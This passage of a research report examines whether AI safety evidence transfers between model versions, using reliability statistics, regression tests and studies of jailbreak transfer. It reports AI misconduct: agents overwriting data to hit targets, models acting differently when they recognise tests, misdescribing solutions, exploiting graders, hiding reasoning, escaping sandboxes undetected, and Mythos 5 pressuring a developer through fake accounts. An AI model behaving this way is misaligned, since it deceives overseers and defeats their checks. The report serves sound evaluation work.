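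Littlewood and Wright reached a similar conclusion with a different model. They supposed that three earlier products had each handled 10 million demands without a failure. For most of the priors they tried, this gave a fourth product only about a 75% chance of doing the same. They conjectured a general pattern in which the chance approaches 3/4 after three products and so would approach 6/7, or about 86%, after six. When the fourth product had its own record of 10 million demands without a failure, the chance rose above 90% for every prior they used.

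### The same system in new conditions

The calculations also apply when the system stays the same and its surroundings change. The assessor then needs to believe that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues cite Ariane's guidance unit as a famous case where that belief was wrong.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) apply the idea in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* to a self-driving car that has driven in a city during autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. They object that assessors tend to either reuse such evidence in full or discard it. In their example, adverse situations such as rain and poor visibility make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. They use this difference to justify 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer.

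The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. The claim to support is weaker: that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the paper's method gives a guaranteed confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. The 1,000 old scenarios are therefore worth about 120 new ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

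The exchange rate needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper omits its proof, and the formula that Salako and colleagues published for the same kind of assertions gives about 85% for these inputs instead of 89.9%. The general finding that old evidence adds some confidence, but adds less as it accumulates, does not depend on the exact figure.

This method suits an AI model that stays the same while its developer offers it to new users. An assessor could compare how often existing and new users make difficult or dangerous requests, much as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare the weather. They leave changes to the system itself, including software updates, for future work.

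### How well the assumptions fit AI

All of these calculations assume that each use is an independent draw from a stable mixture of tasks. People use AI models in ways that break this assumption, though an assessor can sometimes correct for that.

#### Harder work

Customers tend to give a more capable model longer and harder tasks. Salako and colleagues calculate a system's overall failure rate by multiplying the failure rate for each type of demand by that type's share of use, then adding the results.

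Suppose 1% of the old model's million tasks were long ones that took hours. The clean record includes only 10,000 long tasks. If long tasks make up half of the successor's work, the old record supports a limit of 1.5 in 10,000 for the new mixture, which is 50 times the original limit of 3 in a million. This is true even if the successor is exactly as safe as the old model at every type of task.

Testers can use the same formula to err on the side of safety. If they include a larger share of difficult tasks than customers will bring, the test results will overstate the failure rate in real use. Salako and colleagues caution that testers may be wrong about which types of task are difficult. This is a serious risk with a new AI model, because it may fail at tasks that people find easy.

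#### Attackers who choose their inputs

A limit on the average failure rate gives almost no protection against someone who is looking for failures. Suppose a certain hidden instruction on a web page always makes the model delete files. The old record is consistent with such an instruction turning up in as many as 3 of every million tasks. If attackers discover it and plant it on popular pages, so that it appears in 1% of tasks, the failure rate will be 1%, more than 3,000 times the limit, even though the model has not changed.

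For claims about misuse, the assessor should therefore set aside the number of uses without a failure and ask how hard skilled people have tried to cause one. A week of work by a good team of attackers may be better evidence than a million ordinary tasks, but the formula cannot convert one into the other.

#### Failures that come in clusters

Salako and Zhao use a model that includes λ, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The value of λ is unknown, so the assessor states only how likely successive results are to be correlated. For any given λ, n clean tests give about as much evidence as n × (1 − λ) independent ones. If λ is 90%, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the successor's 10,000 clean tests count as only 1,000. The limit then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

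They explain that software failures cluster, for example because a run of similar inputs may all trigger the same fault, or because one failure may corrupt the program's internal state and lead to others. Both can happen with AI models. One company may send the same request thousands of times with small variations, and a model that makes a mistake early in a long task may build on it later. If the million tasks came from 2,000 customers who each repeated much the same job, the record may be little better evidence than 2,000 independent uses. An assessor should count customers or kinds of job as well as tasks.

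Doubt about independence can also make further testing pointless. Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more clean tests will eventually lower the guaranteed confidence. A long clean run might come from a reliable system or from an unreliable one whose failures arrive in rare, long clusters. Testers can reduce this doubt by varying the tasks and resetting the model's working environment between them.

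#### A model that acts differently when watched

Test results put an upper limit on the failure rate only under test conditions. If the successor can recognise a test and is more careful during one, its 10,000 clean results put no limit on how often it deletes files when it believes nobody is checking. Running more of the same tests would not help. On this point, the old model's million customer tasks are better evidence about the old model than any test, provided it could not tell which tasks people would check. They are evidence about the successor only as far as the two models have the same habits.

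## Checking whether behaviour carried over from one model to the next

The most direct way to check whether two models behave alike is to give both the same tasks and compare the results. Researchers have done this for several model families. Newer models were often safer than their predecessors, but not always, and some did worse on one kind of task while their overall score improved.

### Nine pairs of models under pressure to meet a target

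*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios that tempt an AI agent to break a rule to meet a performance target. In one, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial and needs to invite at least 50 eligible people, but only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify. The other 25 have a test result just above the limit. One model decided, without evidence, that these results were data-entry mistakes and overwrote them.

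Each scenario has two versions. In one, the agent is ordered to reach the target, and in the other it is only told what the target is. A panel of AI models graded every run from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted a median grade of 3 or more as a violation. They compared older and newer models from nine product families.

| Family | Older model's violations | Newer model's violations | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
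|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT-5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
| MiniMax M2 to M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
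| Qwen, large | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

Violations fell in five families and rose in four. To calculate the intervals, the researchers drew 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and calculated both models' rates on the same draw. They repeated this 10,000 times. Only the intervals for Grok and GPT exclude zero, so those two increases are the only changes in the violation rate clearly more than chance.

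The other seven results do not show that behaviour stayed the same. Kimi's rate barely moved, but its interval runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 15. The interval for Claude Opus looks much more precise than it is, because resampling cannot create failures that never occurred. Using a more cautious method, Li and colleagues calculate that a model with no violations in 40 scenarios might still commit one in up to 8.8% of such scenarios.

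The scenarios are artificial, and nearly half concern healthcare. Each model attempted each version of a scenario once, and no person checked the AI graders. Small details of a scenario also had a large effect on the results. Across the 12 newer models, agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they analysed data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when they did much the same work for a grant renewal. A different set of 40 scenarios could therefore have given quite different rates. Li and colleagues recommend the scenarios for regression testing, which means running the same tests on each new model version to catch anything that has become worse. They do not offer their figures as estimates of how often models misbehave in real use.

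### Old and fresh attacks on four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. The attack program started with 400 harmful requests and disguised them in different ways, such as through role-play or coded text. Over 200 rounds, it kept the most successful attack of each type and varied it further. Mitra ran this process three times for each model and counted an attack as successful if an AI judge found the answer harmful and not a refusal.

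The attacks succeeded 21.3% of the time against Gemma 1, 19.0% against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. Gemma 3 did worse in each of its three runs than Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 in any of theirs. It also did worst when Mitra sent the 400 requests without any disguise. However, three runs per model are too few to establish statistical significance. The first version of the paper claimed significance because of a programming error, and Mitra withdrew the claim in November.

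The cause is unclear. Gemma 3 was the first of these models that could process images, and Mitra suspects this disrupted its safety training. But the models also differ in size, from 7 billion to 31 billion weights, and nobody outside Google knows what else changed.

Mitra then replayed the attacks developed against each generation on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful answers. Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, while fresh attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded five times as often. Replaying only old attacks would have made Gemma 4 look much safer than it was.

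The attacks also transferred just as poorly from newer models to older ones, because they were mostly specific to the model that the program had developed them against. Their poor transfer to newer models therefore doesn't show that Google fixed the old weaknesses.

The rates depend heavily on the judge and on what counts as a successful attack. A larger model agreed with only 34 of the 46 harmful verdicts it checked. Mitra's first version counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack, which made the rates 2 to 3 times higher for fresh attacks and 6 to 16 times higher for replayed ones. Comparing two models therefore requires using the same judge and the same definition of a successful attack for both.

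### Changes that depend on the type of input

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of models from four developers with the same 726 prompts, which professional testers had written to draw out harmful answers. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made equivalent requests using an image. People rated the answers for harm, giving 82,256 ratings. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

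| Models | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | 30% to 26% | 9% to 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | 12% to 20% | 5% to 19% |
| Pixtral 12B to Pixtral Large | 62% to 55% | 63% to 60% | 61% to 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Qwen Omni | 39% to 34% | 31% to 33% | 47% to 35% |

Attacks became more successful against the GPT and Claude models and less successful against Pixtral and Qwen. Testing GPT-5 with text alone would have shown a slight improvement and missed that attacks with images worked three times as often as before. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused far fewer requests outright, which may explain part of the increase.

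These results are less certain than the number of ratings suggests. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so some of the change may come from the raters. The statistical model meant to adjust for such differences did not fully converge, which means the software did not reach a stable answer. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the older models. The table above uses the figures in the appendix, which match the overall changes the paper reports, but the main text puts GPT-4o's rate for text prompts at about 4%. If that lower figure is right, text attacks on the GPT models became more successful.

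### When the average improves and one category gets worse

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models from seven families to complete 119 short programming tasks, 100 times each. They ran every program to see whether it worked, then ran it again with an input designed to exploit a particular weakness. In all seven families, the newest models wrote code that worked and withstood the attack more often than the earliest models tested.

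Some kinds of weakness still became more common. GPT-4o's working programs never read memory outside the permitted area, but those from OpenAI's newest models sometimes did. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek were also more likely than earlier models to write programs that an attacker could overload. For one task, earlier models had used a plain text search, while the newer ones used more powerful pattern matching, which let a malicious user supply a pattern that takes far too long to process. These rates cover only programs that worked, and newer models got more programs to work, so the sets being compared partly differ. The researchers still recommend that developers compare versions separately for each type of weakness.

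To check whether behaviour carried over, a developer could, for example, give an old and a new model the same 1,000 requests that both should refuse, and have the same graders check the answers. A request counts as fixed if only the old model gave harmful help, and as newly failing if only the new one did.

| Category | Requests | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Fixed | Newly failing |
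|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 400 | 40 | 20 | 26 | 6 |
| Fraud | 300 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Weapons | 200 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Surveillance | 100 | 4 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 90 | 60 | 56 | 26 |

The overall failure rate falls from 9% to 6%, but the rate for surveillance almost quadruples, from 4% to 15%. A paired analysis uses only the requests on which the two models differ. There are 13 of these in the surveillance category, and the new model does worse on 12. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen about 0.3% of the time. Because the developer looked at four categories, the probability of such a split in at least one of them is higher, but still no more than about 1.4%.

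The developer can also calculate how large the change might be. If f of the n requests are fixed and w newly fail, the failure rate changes by (w − f)/n, and the 95% interval is roughly ±1.96 × √(w + f − (w − f)²/n)/n around that value. That gives a fall of 3.0 ± 1.8 percentage points for all requests and a rise of 11.0 ± 6.7 points for surveillance requests.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise because both models get the same easy and hard requests. If the developer treated the two sets of results as unrelated samples, the overall interval would widen to plus or minus 2.3 points, and matching the precision of the paired analysis would take about 1,700 requests.

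The average failure rate also depends on how many requests of each kind the developer included. If half had been about surveillance, with the same failure rates in each category, the average would have been 10% instead of 6.8%. The average is therefore useful only if the mix of requests in the test resembles the mix in actual use.

Anthropic publishes results by category for its own models. It describes the safeguards results for Opus 5.5 as broadly comparable overall to those for Opus 5, but the new model gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly when the requests were about illegal drugs.

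### Predicting which answers will change

Many individual answers can change even when the average score hardly moves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. The newer model's accuracy was 2.1 percentage points higher, but it gave wrong answers to 365 of the 1,245 questions that the older model had answered correctly. It must therefore have correctly answered about 430 questions that the older model got wrong. Some of the older model's correct answers to the 365 questions were probably lucky guesses, since it had tended to be less confident about them.

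Developers could do much less testing if a signal from the model predicted which correct answers an update would turn wrong. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including the new model's confidence and how differently the two models rated the same answer. None worked best for every task or every update. On the multiple-choice questions, they compared pairs of questions the old model had got right, where the new model got one right and the other wrong. The new model was less confident about the one it got wrong in 82% to 85% of these pairs. But this requires knowing which answers the old model got right. Without that knowledge, confidence identified the newly wrong answers only 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

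Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model clearly improved accuracy in only one of three cases. The study covered small, freely available models and measured correct answers, so the signals might work better or worse for safety. For now, developers have to test for changes in behaviour to find out which behaviours have changed.

### How to run a comparison

Both models should get identical tasks, instructions, tools and settings. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new methods of attack. The updated tests are a better measure of current risk, but Sonnet 5's score is comparable with an older model's only if the older model has taken them too. The tests must also measure the same thing in both models, which is harder to guarantee if the new one recognises them as tests.

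It is best to run both models in the same period, since a provider can change a model without renaming it. In a small trial with seven Claude models, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected that Anthropic had made an unannounced change. But an unchanged model's answers can also vary, and one failure is not enough to show which explanation is right.

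To measure this ordinary variation, the developer can run the old model twice on the same tasks. If its answers differ between runs on 5% of them, a similar share of differences between the old and new models does not indicate a real change. Repeating each task several times also helps, but the analysis should group the repeats by task, because a thousand answers to 50 tasks cover only 50 situations.

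Comparing two models' safeguards or refusals requires both old and new attacks. Rerunning the old attacks takes little effort and shows whether a known weakness has come back. Testers should give the new attacks the same time, budget and skill on both models, because a week of new attacks on the successor isn't comparable to a day's work on its predecessor a year earlier.

Finally, the developer should decide before the test how much worse the new model's result may be, because it may be tempted to choose a generous margin after seeing the numbers. If the margin is 2 percentage points in every category, a category passes only if the top of its interval is below 2. In the example, weapons passes because its interval runs from −6.4 to +0.4. Cyberattacks and fraud also pass, but surveillance fails.

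A small category can fail the test even when its results show no decline. If 5 of the 100 surveillance requests had been fixed and another 5 had newly failed, the net change would have been zero, but the interval would still have been plus or minus 6.2 points. With the same share of requests changing, the developer would need about 960 requests to show that the failure rate had risen by no more than 2 points. On Li and colleagues' 40 scenarios, only the Claude Opus and MiniMax pairs would pass a 2-point test, and the caution about rare failures applies to the Claude Opus result.

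Chishti and colleagues propose a similar rule for companies that build products on other people's models. The company sets a limit for each category of risk and holds back any update that exceeds one until someone has reviewed it. In their trial of 25 prompts, each run three to five times, code for logins and databases mostly stayed stable, while tasks that required an exact output format changed more. They acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many repeats are enough. A developer could start setting limits by considering how much harm one more failure would do, and allow a much smaller increase in failures involving weapons than in badly formatted output.

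### How much carries over

These studies show that safety does not always improve from one model to the next. They also provide some evidence about the probability that a successor is no worse than its predecessor, which was hard to justify in the earlier calculations. The three safety studies that report an overall failure rate contain 16 comparisons between an older and a newer model: nine from Li and colleagues, four from Ford and colleagues, and three between successive generations of Gemma. The newer model had the lower failure rate in nine of the 16, or 56%. This is only a rough guide, because several of the differences could be due to chance and some product families appear twice. But an assessor who wants to claim a probability of 90% needs specific evidence about the two models being compared.

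Some behaviour does carry over from one model to the next. In Li and colleagues' study, the Claude Opus, GPT and GLM families had the lowest violation rates, in the same order, among both the older and the newer models. In both generations that Ford and colleagues tested, Claude models were the hardest to attack and Pixtral models were the easiest. In all four generations of Gemma, attacks that asked for harassment succeeded less than 6% of the time.

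Weaknesses carry over too. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that almost every model, old or new, wrote code that let an attacker insert false entries into a log.

Behaviour can also be quite stable between two releases from the same developer. Anthropic found, for example, that Opus 5 handled harmful requests in long conversations much as Opus 4.8 had, although its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. But a propensity can change a lot within a model family, as the rise of almost 23 points for Grok shows.

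The usefulness of the old result depends on how strict the safety claim is. In Li and colleagues' nine pairs of models, the violation rate rose or fell by an average of about 8 percentage points. If an old model broke the rules in 1% of such scenarios, it is reasonable to expect, before any testing, that its successor will break them in fewer than 30%. But a claim that the successor will stay below 2% needs new tests.

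## Checking whether the old tests still measure the same thing

Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of tests someone built. Between one model and the next, a test can become too easy or its answers can leak. The new model may also recognise the test more often, or do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. In each case, the same score can mean something different.

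### Tests that have become too easy

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers Model 2, an unreleased model that was noticeably better at many internal tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests are saturated, meaning they "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

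In February, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests of autonomous AI research, and it relied mainly on a staff survey instead. None of the 16 participants believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and surrounding software. If those 16 people were a random sample, the result would still be consistent with about 17% of all staff believing it. People's estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

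METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* identifies this survey as the main support for Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. A successor has no such evidence on the day it comes out.

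On one of the saturated tests, the score also depended heavily on the set-up. The task was to make a piece of software called a kernel run faster, and Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with new surrounding software, but less than half that in the standard set-up, which left it below the 300-fold threshold.

Tests of propensity can saturate when models stop failing. If two models both score perfectly, which can easily happen with only 40 scenarios, the test cannot show which is safer.

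### Answers that have leaked

A model can do well on a test because the answers were in its training data, or because it finds them online during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes the second problem in BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Some of the answers had appeared in academic papers, blog posts and GitHub discussions, where a model could come across them while searching. More unusually, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

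Leakage tends to inflate the newer model's scores more, because that model usually trains on more recent data, which includes more pages about the test. A leaked capability test makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which may waste effort but errs on the side of caution. A leaked propensity test is worse, because the model may have learned the right answers to the test scenarios without becoming safer in others.

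Developers can reduce the problem. For the February assessment, Anthropic generated many of its alignment scenarios afresh for each run and kept them out of training. The public test sets it used all contained canary strings, which are unusual sequences of characters that let a developer find the files and exclude them from training data. Anthropic knew of no case of Opus 4.6 being trained on its alignment tests. But a canary string doesn't help if someone copies a question into a blog post without the string, or if the developer's training tasks closely resemble the test. Anthropic also recognised such a resemblance as a reason to trust a result less.

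### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with because a model may recognise even a new test as a test.

Anthropic's automated audits measure whether a model's awareness of a test is linked to its choices. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

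The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, got a much higher figure with a looser measure. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The two figures don't conflict, because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it.

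A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests how much a model's awareness of being tested can distort a comparison. The experiment gave two models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Shortcuts without the extra line | Shortcuts with the extra line |
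|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model took the shortcut less often than the older one, by 23 percentage points without the line and 46 points with it. A tester whose set-up was obviously a test would have seen twice the improvement.

This was one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But the newer model also took almost no shortcuts in most of a wider set of similar tasks. At first this looked like a real gain in honesty, but a closer reading showed that the model had sometimes misdescribed its own solutions. It also exploited weaknesses in the grading of a programming task outside that set.

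Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct, and worsened them if it was wrong. The line in peralice's experiment also hinted at the purpose, which may be why it had such a large effect on Fable 5.2.

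A model may also be more willing to do harm in a test if it believes nothing in the test is real. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, a 2025 study of freely available models, notes that they can comply with harmful requests more readily when there seem to be no real consequences. Because test awareness may make a model look less safe than it is, an assessor can't correct for it by slightly lowering every new model's safety score.

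This uncertainty has already led to a disagreement over why newer models look safer. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they then tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

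### Counting awareness without measuring its effect

cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure how often awareness occurs, but objects that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. Readers learn neither the direction of the change nor its size.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of transcripts, misbehaves at rate *v* in those, and misbehaves at rate *u* in the rest. The overall rate is then

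r = a × v + (1 − a) × u.

In real use, a model will usually have less reason to suspect a test, so the assessor mainly wants to know *u*, the misbehaviour rate when the model does not recognise the test. *u* cannot be calculated if the developer publishes only the overall misbehaviour rate, *r*, and the awareness rate, *a*. If a model misbehaves in 1% of transcripts and awareness has no effect, *u* is also 1%. If awareness prevents all misbehaviour, *u* is 1% divided by the share of transcripts in which the model did not recognise the test. That gives 1.6% when awareness is 36% and 1.8% when it is 43%, so the rise from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 would matter little by itself. When awareness is 96%, *u* is 25%.

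Even these figures rest on the assumption that the model is equally likely to recognise any of the tests. In practice, it probably recognises the most artificial ones, which may be more or less tempting than the rest.

According to cheema, the system card comes closest to an answer when it acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested affects Anthropic's confidence in its safety, which is a reason for caution but doesn't establish how much is needed. Anthropic was more specific in February about an earlier model, Opus 4.6. It judged that awareness had a "moderate effect" on that model, mainly on its willingness to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic had run most of its important tests twice, once normally and once while altering the model's internal activity to suppress the belief that it was in a test. A developer that can do this can also publish both results, so cheema's criticism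 seems fair.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. Finding none is good evidence of safety only if the model could not have planned anything serious without writing it down.

In February, Anthropic said it had little confidence that any model's written reasoning is complete. But it argued that if a topic does not appear in Opus 4.6's written reasoning, the model cannot be reasoning about it through a long series of steps. When testers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it solved them just as well, so the original wording probably did not contain a hidden message. However, the model did a little better when testers gave it meaningless filler such as "1 2 3" in place of reasoning, which is weak evidence that some useful calculation takes place outside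 the text.

By December, at least one model from another company could do a lot of reasoning without writing it out. UK AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had solved only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

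An argument like Anthropic's therefore needs new measurements for each model. An old model might be able to do 6 minutes' worth of work without writing out its reasoning, while its successor can do 40. If the same monitor found nothing in the same number of transcripts from each, the result would be weaker evidence about the successor. Anthropic's 2025 report on Opus 4 listed a large increase in unreadable reasoning as a change that could stop the report from applying to later models.

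Newer models can also be harder to monitor from their actions alone. UK AISI instructed models to try to leave a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of its total. The refusals also make the comparison less exact, because the remaining attempts may differ from those of earlier models. Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

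UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) concludes that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The institute had warned of this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. In the technical report behind the December findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

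### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test saturates, the developer needs a harder one, but scores on the two tests are not comparable. To address this, the developer can run the old and new models on both tests. Suppose each test has 100 tasks and the models get these results.

| Test | Old model | New model | Difference in log-odds (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test | 88 | 97 | 1.5 ± 1.3 |
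| New test | 20 | 55 | 1.6 ± 0.6 |

The four scores together show that ability rose, although the old model's 88 on the old test and the new model's 55 on the new test might suggest a fall if seen alone.

The last column uses log-odds to put both tests on one scale. The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures, so a score of 88 gives ln(88/12), or about 2.0. A common assumption is that the log-odds equals the model's ability minus the test's difficulty. Subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's on the same test then removes the difficulty and leaves the difference in ability. If both tests measure the same ability, the two differences should roughly agree, as they do here.

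The intervals show that the old test measures the difference about half as precisely as the new one. Both tests have the same number of tasks, but the old test is less precise because it is saturated, with the new model failing only three of its tasks.

Linking has to happen while the old model is still available and can still do some of the new tasks. Errors also add up along a chain of tests. If a developer linked four pairs of models, the interval for the total change would be twice as wide as for one link, or about ±1.3. If the two differences don't match, linking doesn't explain why. The new model might have seen the old test's answers or recognised one of the tests, or the tests might measure different abilities.

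### What the other remedies leave unsolved

Developers should stop using a saturated test as evidence that a model cannot do something. They still have some reason to keep running it, because it can reveal an unexpected fall in ability. But they may not have another test to replace it. After Anthropic's research tests saturated, the company's judgement depended on the opinions of 16 people.

Keeping some test items unpublished lets developers measure leakage. Suppose an old model scores 60% on the published items and 58% on the unpublished ones, which suggests that the two sets are about equally hard. Its successor scores 80% and 65%. The gain is 20 points on the published items but only 7 on the unpublished ones, and leakage may account for much of the difference. With 100 unpublished items, though, the margin of error on the 7-point gain would be about 13 points. The developer would need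 around 400 to be reasonably sure there was any gain. Unpublished items also stop being useful once they get into training data or a public paper, and they don't help if a model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test is unfamiliar.

To measure the effect of awareness, testers can run each scenario with and without a cue that it is a test. They should do this for both models, because the cue barely affected Fable 5.1 but greatly affected Fable 5.2. But the version without a cue may still look like a test to the model, and the model's statements are not a reliable way to tell. In about 32,000 runs with six models, *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals better than awareness expressed in the models' reasoning did, although this was only a correlation.

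Testers can look inside a model for signs that it believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions revealed such cases during the audit of Opus 4.6. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that interpretability tools found unspoken suspicion of being tested in about 29% of test transcripts from Mythos Preview. But nobody knows how many cases these tools miss, and training rewards the descriptions only for allowing a good reconstruction, not for being accurate.

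Comparing tests with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, avoids some of this difficulty. But a new model gets little real use before release, so the comparison comes late.

Developers could also try to make models worse at recognising tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from pretraining data, but admits that the case rests mostly on intuition so far. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment at a later stage of training in which researchers removed every training example that showed evaluation awareness, but awareness still increased during training. Pretraining data might matter more, but nobody has shown this yet.

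None of these remedies restores reasoning that has disappeared from the text. Testers can measure how much reasoning a model does without writing it down, as UK AISI did, and trust text-based monitoring less as that amount grows.

### How much a fresh assessment adds

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, doubts that a thorough alignment assessment of a new model can make up for being unable to rely on an old model's results.

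It examines Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, a model the company was already using heavily. Anthropic did not believe that the model had dangerous, coherent goals, or that it was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. It had seen the model misbehave to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had actively hidden what they were doing. Anthropic argued that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment, meaning the pursuit of a dangerous goal across many situations.

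The argument depends on that "probably", which Redwood Research calls the reliability of the assessment. Redwood agrees that models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it bases this on what one would expect before seeing any assessment. On this view, the assessment added little confidence, and nobody has yet had to rely on it.

Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is coherently misaligned, and suppose aligned models always pass the assessment. If the assessment would catch 70% of misaligned models, a pass lowers that chance to about 1.6%. If it would catch only 10%, because a capable model could recognise the tests and behave well in them, a pass lowers it to about 4.5%.

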